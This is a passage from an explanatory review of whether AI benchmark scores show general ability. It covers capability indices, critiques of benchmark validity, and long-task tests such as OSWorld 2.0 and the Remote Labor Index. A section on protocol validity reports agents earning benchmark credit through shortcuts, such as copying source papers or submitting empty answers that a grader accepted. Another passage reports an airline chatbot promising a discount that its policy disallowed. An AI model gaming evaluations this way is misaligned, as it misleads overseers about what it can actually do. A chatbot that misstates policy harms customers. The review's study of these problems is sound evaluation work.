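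This is better evidence for the index than its ranking of GPT-5 above GPT-4. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the index already includes several programming tests, so a strong result on those tasks doesn't show that the index can predict how well a model would teach a class or plan a funeral.

*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 30 benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser. Its capability scores ranked models much as Epoch AI's index did, with a correlation of 0.84. Some agreement was inevitable, because at least six of the 30 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, are also among the 38 used by Ho and colleagues.

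They also found that progress had been uneven. Tests of choosing and calling software functions were largely saturated, programming was improving fastest, and office workflows were still the hardest. A single rising index would hide these differences. A company that wants to automate its invoices would learn more from the office workflow results than from the index.

The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding new information about any model.

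The researchers' estimates suggest that progress at the frontier sped up in about April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The acceleration may be real, since developers began releasing models trained to reason at length later that year. But the detection method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations where progress was steady. The combined score makes long trends visible, but researchers still need other evidence to show that a trend has changed.

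### The second component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component explains about half of the variation, a smaller share than Ren and colleagues found, probably in part because Epoch's tests are more varied. All the component's weights are positive, so a better score on any benchmark raises it.

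The second component is much weaker. Its largest weights are listed below.

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
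| Visual Physics Comprehension Test | Predicting movement from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

A model gets a high score on this component if it is relatively good at acting as an agent and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". A negative score means that a model is worse at office work than its overall level would suggest, not that it is bad at it.

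Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their formula's errors. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

Epoch AI describes the second component as only borderline significant because it was barely larger than chance would produce in random data of the same shape. Epoch AI also estimated missing scores from the results of the most similar models, which probably makes models look more alike than they are and may hide smaller differences. The component could also shrink, since Claude's relative weakness in mathematics had nearly disappeared in later models.

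### General ability, compute or shared priorities

Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

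A third explanation is that the component mostly measures the scale of a model's training. Among Ren and colleagues' base models, its correlation with training compute was 96.5%. Similarly, in a group of children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary and running speed will be strongly correlated because older children do better at both, not because a large vocabulary makes children run faster.

One test is to compare models that used equal amounts of compute. Suppose that two benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.9 with compute and a correlation of 0.85 with each other. The correlation that remains after allowing for compute is

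(0.85 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.04 / 0.19 ≈ 0.21.

Kearns develops a more elaborate statistical model in which scale affects an AI model's abilities, and those abilities affect its scores, with some error. The dominant factor disappears in this statistical model, so Kearns regards it as a stand-in for scale. Kearns also reports that the statistical model predicts results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' method.

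However, more compute might make a model better at everything by producing a general ability, much as extra years of education might for a person. Controlling for compute would then also remove the effect of that ability. Kearns's result is good evidence that scale explains much of the correlation, but it can't rule out that scale produced a general ability.

Compute also explains less when models from different years are compared. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about sixfold a year, and that better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year. The frontier as a whole rose by about 0.55 units a year. If these estimates are right, roughly half of the progress came from something other than more compute. But they are very uncertain, and the yearly fall in compute could plausibly be anywhere from zero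 to fiftyfold.

Epoch AI cites the second component as weak evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It suggests that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. If one kind of training improved everything, developers would have less reason to pay for separate training data for each industry. But they might buy the data and then find that the skills carry over anyway.

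Experiments are a better way to settle this than correlations because they change one thing at a time. Huan and colleagues found that training a model only on mathematics improved its coding when they used reinforcement learning, but worsened it when the model learned by imitating worked solutions. Skills can therefore carry over from one field to another, as the deep view predicts, but they don't always. The most likely explanation for the first component is a mixture, in which scale raises many abilities together and developers then spend money on those that lag behind.

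The answer matters most for predictions about tasks that no benchmark covers. In a deep world, a high index would be a good reason to expect competence at almost anything. In a contingent world, it would support that expectation only for tasks that developers have chosen to train for, and broad progress would continue only while they could afford to fund it. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something very unusual and seeing whether the results follow the first component. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model.

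### Differences between models and breadth within one model

Even if one component explained all the variation in scores, that would not show that any model was general. Correlations depend on how models differ from one another, not on how well they do overall, as in this invented example.

| Model | Knowledge test | Robotics test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 2% |
| B | 85% | 4% |
| C | 90% | 6% |

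The two tests have a correlation of exactly 1, and a single component explains 100% of the variation, yet all three models are nearly useless at robotics. If they had all scored 0% on robotics, the researchers would have had to drop that column, because standardising scores with no variation means dividing by zero. This kind of analysis therefore can't include the tasks that no model can do, which are the clearest limits on generality.

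A combined score can also hide a gap in a model's abilities, just as an MMLU average can hide a weak subject. If four tests have equal weight and the same average and spread of scores, a model that scores 70% on all of them gets the same total as one that scores 95%, 95%, 85% and 5%.

Each benchmark score is an average over many questions, which hides some of the differences between models before the analysis begins. Krsteski and colleagues cite research in which models with identical overall accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the individual questions. Another study they cite found about five times as many dimensions in results for single questions as in overall scores. The finding that one dimension dominates therefore results partly from averaging thousands of questions into a few dozen scores.

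Intelligence tests for people don't have to check whether someone can remember what happened yesterday, learn the way to a new office or notice when a plan has stopped working, because almost everyone who takes the tests can do these things, whether they score high or low. An AI model could have the highest combined score ever recorded and still lack any of these abilities. If every other model lacked them too, no one could tell from the table of scores.

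## What high scores fail to show about general ability

No set of benchmark scores can prove that a system is general, and some critics argue that benchmarks can't measure general ability at all, however many researchers combine. Scores can still be evidence of generality, but how strong that evidence is depends on how researchers chose the tasks, how the model learned to do them and how testers ran the test. The gap between scores and useful ability is easiest to see when models have to finish whole pieces of work. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a model that scored 83.5% on a set of short computer tasks completed only 20.6% of a set of long ones.

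### Tasks chosen because they were available

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that a benchmark of general ability contains whatever its makers happened to collect, and that adding more tests doesn't solve the problem. They compare it to a museum in the children's book that inspired their title. The Muppet Grover visits the museum, which claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. One room is for carrots and another is for tall things, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

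ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, takes its categories from an English word database built for another purpose. They range from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". About 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. The makers of GLUE, a set of language tests, did not start from a theory of what understanding language involves. They informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and narrowed them down mainly on practical grounds such as licensing. Microsoft nevertheless called it "an important milestone toward general AI" when its model beat the human baseline on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE.

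Raji and colleagues object to claims that high benchmark scores show general vision or language ability. They set artificial general intelligence aside, but their objection applies even more strongly to claims about it. MMLU's questions came from free practice material and APPS's problems came from programming sites, so both tests overrepresent whatever people had already put online.

Leaving out most tasks does not by itself make a benchmark unrepresentative. Opinion polls leave out most people, yet a random sample of 1,000 can estimate a country's views to within about three percentage points. This works because pollsters know roughly who lives in the country. Nobody has a list of all the tasks in the world, or an agreed way to count them, so nobody can sample them at random. Expanding MMLU to a million exam questions would therefore not fix its main problem, which is that it contains only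 exam questions.

Raji and colleagues also object that scores lose their context. They quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, but someone checking whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat might want 99% or more. Averaging the two scores gives a percentage point the same weight on both tasks.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

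In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) investigated how common such weaknesses are. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and an AI model cut these to 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, they recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks and scoring, and the evidence supporting its claims.

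| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Paper defines the quality being measured | 78.2% |
| Definition is contested | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Random sampling of tasks, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Exact matching of answers, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to | 53.4% |

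In 12.3% of cases, benchmark makers used only tasks that were easy to obtain, and in another 27.0% some of their tasks were, though a later passage in the paper seems to give 27.0% as the total. Bean and colleagues use the AIME competition to show how this can distort a score. Competitors can't use calculators, so the problems have numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score would therefore be a poor guide to its performance on similar problems with larger numbers.

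The review shows that many papers lack evidence that their benchmarks are valid, but those benchmarks may still measure the right thing. The percentages are approximate. For the 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. But only 16.0% of the reviewed papers checked whether differences between models could be due to luck, so these problems are unlikely to change the conclusion that most benchmark makers skip this check.

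### Whether combining tests solves the problem

*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) argues that benchmarks can't characterise broader capabilities "even when aggregated". The paper points out that a good scholar and an answer key can both score 100% on an exam, so the score alone doesn't show that the test-taker understands anything.

A low score can also mislead. The cleaner wrasse, a reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, solved a laboratory feeding puzzle faster than chimpanzees and one researcher's four-year-old daughter. Saxon and colleagues suggest that a robot built to do the wrasse's job would need this kind of skill but not the ability to solve school arithmetic problems.

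Combined scores can predict some things beyond the benchmarks they include. Ho and colleagues' index, for example, was a good guide to the length of software tasks that models could complete.

Benchmark labels such as "knowledge" and "reasoning" may not correspond to separate abilities. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. The rankings from a knowledge test and a reasoning test were often about as similar as those from two tests with the same label. If the two abilities were clearly separate, tests with the same label should rank models more similarly.

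Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

BBQ, a test of social bias, shows that a benchmark's label can mislead readers about what it measures. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. This fits the high correlation between BBQ and MATH in Burnell and colleagues' older data.

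Desai and colleagues did not remove the general dimension that most benchmarks share, which could make knowledge and reasoning look more alike than they are. Their method still separated some qualities. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones, so one score could not have replaced the other. A combined score can be a fairly good predictor even when its components have misleading names.

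### Right answers and the methods behind them

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that no set of problems with known answers can demonstrate generality, because a correct answer doesn't reveal the method behind it. One of his examples is the problem of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two red corner squares are removed. They can't, because each domino covers one red and one black square, but 30 red and 32 black squares remain.

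A program that tried every arrangement would also answer no. It would have to start again on a larger board, whereas the argument about colours would still work. Both methods get the same mark on the original problem, but the argument about colours is much more general.

This is a good objection to treating a test result as proof, but a result can be evidence without being proof. The odds that a system is general change as follows:

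odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a general system passes / chance that a narrow system passes).

Suppose a system is equally likely to be general or narrow, and a general system has a 90% chance of passing a benchmark while a narrow one has a 30% chance. A pass raises the probability that the system is general from 50% to 75%. If the answers have leaked and a narrow system also has a 90% chance of passing, the probability stays at 50% after a pass.

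Testers should therefore choose problems that a narrow method is likely to fail. With the dominoes, they could use a board too large for a program to try every arrangement. Huang and colleagues similarly rewrote MATH problems so that the original method no longer worked.

### Why exams can work for people

Human exams are finite samples too, and people still use them to make predictions. Roitblat accepts that intelligence tests predict children's later grades, although he calls the relationship fairly weak. He argues that the same inference fails for machines because they don't meet the tests' assumptions. However, machines seem to partly meet some of these assumptions.

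| Condition that helps an exam predict | Whether models meet it |
|---|---|
| The questions are new to the test-taker | Often not. One Qwen model reproduced the endings of over half the MATH-500 problems |
| Practice is limited | No. Training data can contain far more practice material than a person could study |
| Skills in the exam usually accompany skills outside it | Partly. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, but one model became better at mathematics and worse at following instructions |
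| Test-takers share basic abilities that the exam leaves out | Not reliably. A model that passes a law exam may still lose track of a long task |
| Researchers have compared scores with later performance | Sometimes, though often with performance on another benchmark |

Roitblat cites a College Board figure that 20 hours of practice raises a person's score on the SAT, an American college entrance test, by 115 points. A developer can give a model the equivalent of far more practice, so the same score from a model is weaker evidence of ability outside the test.

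A prediction that fails one of these conditions is less reliable but not necessarily worthless, so Roitblat goes too far when he says that human intelligence tests have no validity for machines. He also wrote that current models could not solve insight problems without a known answer. GPT-6 Astra has since solved two of 68 open conjectures of Paul Erdős. Two is a small number, and extensive searching may have helped, but the model can't have copied the solutions, because nobody had found them.

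### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would rather measure how widely a model performs well than whether it is intelligent. They reject the assumptions that some fixed set of tasks represents ability and that a single inner property called intelligence explains success. Their definition of generality is

G(M) = the average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q,

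where f(t) is model M's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is the distribution of tasks that matter.

This avoids an argument about what intelligence is, but somebody still has to choose Q. A model could have a high G if Q consists of exam questions and a very low G if Q consists of freelance jobs, so Raji and colleagues' objection applies here too.

Dhar and colleagues also claim that testing n tasks with m questions each reduces the error in proportion to 1/√(nm). This doesn't follow from their proof, because an earlier step includes a separate error term of about 1/√n that doesn't depend on the number of questions. Suppose a model's true scores have a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks. With four randomly chosen tasks, its average has a standard error of at least 30/√4, or 15 points, even with a million questions per task. With 100 tasks, that minimum falls to 3 points. To measure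 breadth, it's usually better to add different tasks before adding more questions of the same kind.

Their second measure of generality is 1/S, where S is the spread of a model's successes across levels of difficulty. If a model solves everything up to difficulty H and nothing harder, their formula gives S² = H³/12. A model that stops at difficulty 1 then gets a generality of 3.5, while one that stops at difficulty 4 gets 0.43, even though the second model can solve everything the first can. The measure is misleading unless the models compared have similar overall ability.

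Dhar and colleagues' strongest claim is that intelligence-style tests fail to predict useful performance. They support it with two charts. One compares results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with rankings from LMArena, where people vote for the chatbot answers they prefer. The other shows scores for answering questions, extracting information and programming. The rankings differ, but the main text includes no correlation coefficients.

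Two tests can rank models differently and still be strongly correlated. If one test ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the rank correlation is 0.8. LMArena is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, because people may prefer a friendly answer to a more useful one. The charts show that these tests are not interchangeable, but they don't show that abstract puzzles fail to predict practical performance. A better check would compare puzzle scores with how much real work the same models can finish.

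### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a test from 240 freelance projects, including architecture, game development and data analysis. Most are real jobs that professionals had already completed. Each project has a written brief, any files needed for the work and the professional's finished version. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Two of the paper's authors, Dan Hendrycks and Steven Basart, also co-wrote the MMLU, MATH, APPS and MACHIAVELLI papers.

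Trained evaluators judge the results, because computers can't yet reliably mark such varied work. They compare the AI system's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. They agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. The organisers keep 230 projects private so that they don't end up in AI training data.

The best system in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, or about six. Leading models had passed 90% on MMLU by then, so high exam scores did not imply an ability to do most freelance work. But the index gives no credit for an unfinished project, even if an AI system has saved a professional several hours. Mazeika and colleagues cite another study in which models were close to human level on more limited tasks, such as writing and administrative work.

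The 2.5% figure is also a year old and predates the leading models of 2026. It is useful as a starting point, but not as a description of what AI systems can do now.

Even a perfect score would leave much of the economy untested. The projects cover 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a freelance platform. The organisers excluded physical work, projects that require interaction with other people, and work such as search engine optimisation, where the results take time to appear.

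### Long tasks in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0*, from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, covers some of the interaction that the Remote Labor Index leaves out. Its 108 computer tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the AI agent has to file an expense claim through an old company website. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, check it against emails and bank records, notice a message that arrives during the work, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

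A program checks each task's final result against about 27 conditions on average. An agent gets partial credit for meeting some of them, but completes the task only if it meets them all.

| Test | Median time for a person | Best score reported | Date of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | About 2 minutes in the original OSWorld | 83.5% | June 2026 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | About 1.6 hours | 20.6% complete, 54.8% with partial credit | June 2026 |
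| Remote Labor Index | 11.5 hours | 2.5% | October 2025 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the earlier OSWorld test and 20.6% on the new one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 levelled off at around 13% on the new test, while using far less text than Claude. The new test has only 108 tasks, so luck in which tasks were selected could shift the 20.6% by about eight points either way, but that is too little to explain the gap between Claude's two scores.

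When the model failed a task, it had usually done part of the work. It completed 20.6% of tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit, so it averaged about 43% on the tasks it didn't complete ((54.8 − 20.6)/79.4). Agents generally handled the mouse, keyboard and code well, but they forgot instructions, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, and failed to check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors.

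MMLU, MATH and APPS would not reveal most of these weaknesses. Their questions stay the same while the model works, and the model never has to find out what the user wants. Better knowledge or mathematics might help with some steps, but wouldn't necessarily make an agent notice an email that changes the task.

OSWorld 2.0's tasks are more realistic than exam questions, but they aren't a random sample of what people do on computers. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of them, using online tutorials, Reddit discussions and their own work experience.

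By mid-2026, models had largely closed the gap on short desktop tasks and improved enormously on difficult questions with fixed answers, such as those in Humanity's Last Exam. Long tasks with changing information remained much harder in June. The first OSWorld 2.0 scores came before GPT-6 Astra, so this difference may have narrowed since, but better exam scores alone wouldn't show that it had.

### How the test procedure changes a score

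An agent can also get a high score without using the ability the test is supposed to measure. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a test has "protocol validity" only if success requires that ability. The protocol includes the files an agent can open, the websites it can visit, the feedback it receives and the program that marks its work.

They look for three things: a shortcut that the procedure makes available, evidence that the agent used it, and credit that the agent received as a result. If an agent opens a hidden answer file but doesn't use it, its score is still valid. They measure the effect of a shortcut as

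G = score with the shortcut − score without it.

| Test | Shortcut | Score with it | Score without it | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | The marking program accepted an empty submission | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A test of finding causes in data | The data listed causes before their effects | 0.639 | 0.018 | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | The agent could find and copy the source paper | 0.850 | 0.403 | 0.447 |

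The second example would be hard to spot by reading the submitted program. The program assumed that earlier variables in the list might cause later ones, which was always true because of how the test's makers had generated the data. It could therefore do well without inferring causes from the data. This case came from a purpose-built probe, so it shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often.

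Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs from 15 agent benchmarks. On Frontier Science, they found misleading credit in 331 of the 494 passing runs (67.0%), or about 34% of all 960 attempts. They also found it in 24 of 36 runs on AutoLab, another research benchmark. Across the remaining benchmarks the rate was only about 4%, even though the researchers had selected some of those runs because they looked suspicious. Shortcuts therefore seem to be a severe problem in a few tests and a smaller one in many others.

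These counts depend on GPT-5.5, which judged whether each run had used a shortcut. In a check on 53 Frontier Science runs, it identified 29 of the 38 that people had classified as copied and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine solutions. Because it missed more copied runs than it wrongly flagged, the Frontier Science figure may be too low. The sizes of the score increases are less certain, since only five cases had a suitable comparison.

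Using a shortcut can be legitimate. A scientist who finds a published solution has often done the sensible thing, and an AI assistant that does the same may be very useful. A benchmark score obtained this way is misleading only if testers present it as evidence that the agent worked out the solution itself.

Different tools can also make scores hard to compare. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system for OSWorld 2.0 that can run typed commands as well as click and type on the screen, while the main official baselines typically use only the screen. One typed command can rename hundreds of files, a task that might take hundreds of clicks. If such a system scored higher, the improvement could come from its tools rather than its underlying model. Testers should either give the models the same tools or state that they are comparing complete systems.

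The format of the prompt can also affect results, as it does with MMLU. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from an earlier project whose prompts included worked examples. The average rank correlation was 0.25 on four tests that required freely written answers to match a key, against 0.74 on ten others. Only three models appeared in both sets of results, so these figures are rough, but they considered the problem serious enough to exclude the four tests.

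### Questions that benchmarks can answer

Most of these critics still see a use for benchmarks. Raji and colleagues recommend them for specific tasks with a clear context, such as speech recognition. Roitblat accepts them when they test the actual task people care about, such as reading medical scans. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics problems, but find its use as evidence of logical reasoning less clear.

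Saxon and colleagues describe an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a bereavement discount the airline's policy didn't allow. A Canadian court ordered the airline to pay. A general exam score would probably not have predicted this mistake. An airline could instead write down its policies, have another model play difficult customers, such as a stranded traveller or a child playing a prank, and use a program to check whether the chatbot breaks the rules. Because the test can generate new conversations each time, a model can't pass by memorising answers.

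Epoch AI uses benchmarks to answer narrow questions about progress. Its capabilities index can show whether one model generally does better than another across a known collection of tests, but not what either can do outside those tests. Epoch AI also asked forecasters what the best FrontierMath score would be at the end of 2025, and people could check the forecasts without agreeing on a definition of general AI.

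## Tests designed to measure breadth or adaptability directly

MMLU, MATH and APPS each test one kind of task, so readers have to guess how far the results extend. Three newer methods try to measure breadth or adaptability directly. One draws on the tests that psychologists give to people, another rates every question by the abilities it requires, and ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games, measures how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar. These methods reveal gaps that an average score hides, but they still have the usual problems of benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-3, the newest in the series, the best score rose from below 1% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, and the model that scored 62.7% reached 99.9% with different software around it.

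| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Human-style battery | A system's results on tasks that cover ten human mental abilities | Ten scores and a total from 0% to 100% |
| Demand scales | Ratings of what each question demands, and one model's right and wrong answers | The model's level on 18 scales, and its chance of success on a new question |
| ARC-AGI-3 | A system's moves in games that come without instructions | A percentage that compares its moves with those of people playing for the first time |

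### Ten human abilities with equal weight

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The "Levels of AGI" grid left open which tasks to include. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists based on over a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score.

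| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
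| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out text against the clock | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing new memories. It also got 0 of the 4 points for avoiding made-up facts and 0 of the 2 points for visual reasoning. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 10 of those points came from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 as tested could not do.

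The paper supplies task descriptions and examples instead of a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. A developer therefore can't raise the score just by training on a known list of questions. However, two careful graders could give the same system different totals. The published scores are also in whole points, which can hide small improvements. For example, both models scored zero on avoiding made-up facts because neither did well enough to earn a point, but one may still have made up facts less often than the other.

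Both models are now old, so their profiles don't show how close the leading models of 2026 have come to a score of 100%. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought that score was unlikely within a year.

### How strengths offset a missing ability

A system that gets full marks in nine abilities and zero for memory storage scores 90% in total, the same as a system that earns 90% of the marks in every ability. Only the second could learn a new job over several months, because the first would begin every day knowing nothing about the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the first case, compare it to amnesia, and recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

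They also compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. A sum of scores doesn't reflect this limit, but a geometric mean comes closer. It multiplies the ten scores together, each as a fraction of full marks, and takes the tenth root. The second system still gets 90%, but the first gets 0%.

This formula overreacts near zero, however. If the first system earned only 1% of the marks for memory storage, its total would jump from 0% to

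0.01^(1/10) ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0%, which hides all the progress between them. The profile is more useful than either total.

### People as the template

The best argument for using humans as the template is that people are the only known example of general intelligence. A human template also includes abilities that AI benchmarks tend to leave out, such as remembering a conversation from the day before.

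But psychologists based the theory's structure on differences among people, and AI systems may differ from one another in other ways. The ADeLe Team, which developed the demand scales described below, points out that factor analysis, the method those psychologists used, relies on a stable population, and the population of AI models keeps changing. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor in language models' scores, as psychologists do in people's, but not the separate human-like abilities they had expected. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly use the theory as a list of things that people can do, and don't claim that AI systems work like human minds. The mismatch is therefore not a serious objection, since the list can be useful even if the abilities don't separate in the same way in machines.

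The equal weights are harder to defend. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) say that concepts such as reasoning and comprehension make sense for machines, but that working memory and processing speed tell us little about AI systems. Those two account for 20% of the score in *A Definition of AGI*. GPT-5 got only 3 of the 10 points for speed, partly because it was slow at tasks with pictures and sound. Most people would consider a system very general if it could do any task, even slowly.

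Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about "capability contortions", workarounds that create a "brittle illusion" of generality. For example, a developer can make up for missing long-term memory by putting a huge amount of text in the prompt, or reduce made-up facts by adding a search tool. People use notebooks and libraries too, so a workaround isn't necessarily a defect. The better objection is that long prompts are expensive and become impractical for work that builds up over days or weeks. Testers could check this with tasks of that length.

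Google DeepMind released its own cognitive framework for measuring progress towards AGI in March 2026, with a different list of abilities. The ADeLe Team considers it similar to *A Definition of AGI* but better grounded, and criticises both for lacking general scales of difficulty. The team also mentions a set of scales that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published in June 2025. Experts use judgement to place AI systems on these scales instead of calculating their levels from test results, which is simpler for policymakers but harder to check.

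### Rating each question by what it demands

Zhou and colleagues start from the questions. They rate each one from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales:

- eleven for general abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds
- five for areas of knowledge, such as natural science and everyday life
- two for other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person

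In a classic psychology puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The scale for time separates long questions from hard ones. If a question contains ten easy additions and a model has a 95% chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting them all right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The length makes failure much more likely, but the question still requires only simple arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues also record how hard each answer is to guess. A question with four options gets 75%, the chance that a blind guess is wrong.

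Rating questions by hand would take too long, so the researchers had GPT-4o use the written scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on consensus ratings, which GPT-4o's ratings matched well (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement). The rated questions form a test set called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

### Fitting an ability profile

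To find a model's level on one scale, such as knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues do the following:

1. At each level of the scale, keep only the questions that don't rate higher on any other scale. Otherwise a model might fail a science question because of its mathematics.
2. Calculate the share of these questions that the model answers correctly at each level.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to the results.
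4. Read off the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. This is its ability.

The curve comes from item response theory, with a question's difficulty set to the level it demands. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If the curve had a slope of 1, the model would have about a 79% chance of answering a level 3 question correctly and a 33% chance at level 5.

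That model answered 62% of the 3,785 natural science questions correctly. If testers repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times each, its average would fall below 40%, but its estimated ability would stay at 4.3 because the share of correct answers at each level wouldn't change. Unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index, the estimate also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

The method still needs an assumption about levels with hardly any questions. Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20, where they assume every model fails, and give it half the total weight in the fit. Ability estimates above 5 therefore depend partly on this choice.

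The 15 profiles fit what other researchers have found about training. Larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length were better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. They were also better at understanding people's minds, but only about 300 questions tested this.

### What the ratings revealed about existing benchmarks

A good test of a single ability needs questions at many levels of that ability and should require little of any other. Many of the 20 benchmarks fell short of this. A Chinese civil service exam, which AI researchers use to test logical reasoning, also required considerable ability on most of the other scales. Several tests of reasoning about time had too narrow a range of difficulty to distinguish well between models. Most benchmarks required no social understanding or spatial reasoning, so even an average score across all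 20 would be a poor measure of either.

The ADeLe Team later compared what 14 benchmarks claim to measure with what they do measure. It gave each benchmark a percentage, which seems to be the number of abilities the benchmark both claims to measure and does measure, divided by the number it either claims to measure or does measure. SciBench, a test of university science, had the highest percentage, at 40%. MMLU-Pro got 17%, and nine benchmarks got 0%.

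These figures look too harsh. Zhou and colleagues had praised MMLU-Pro for covering a wide range of demands, and it is meant to test many subjects. A benchmark can be useful without isolating one ability. A driving test, for example, checks eyesight, judgement and knowledge of the rules together. A low percentage is therefore a weak reason to stop using a benchmark, though it is a good reason not to cite it as evidence of, say, logical reasoning in general.

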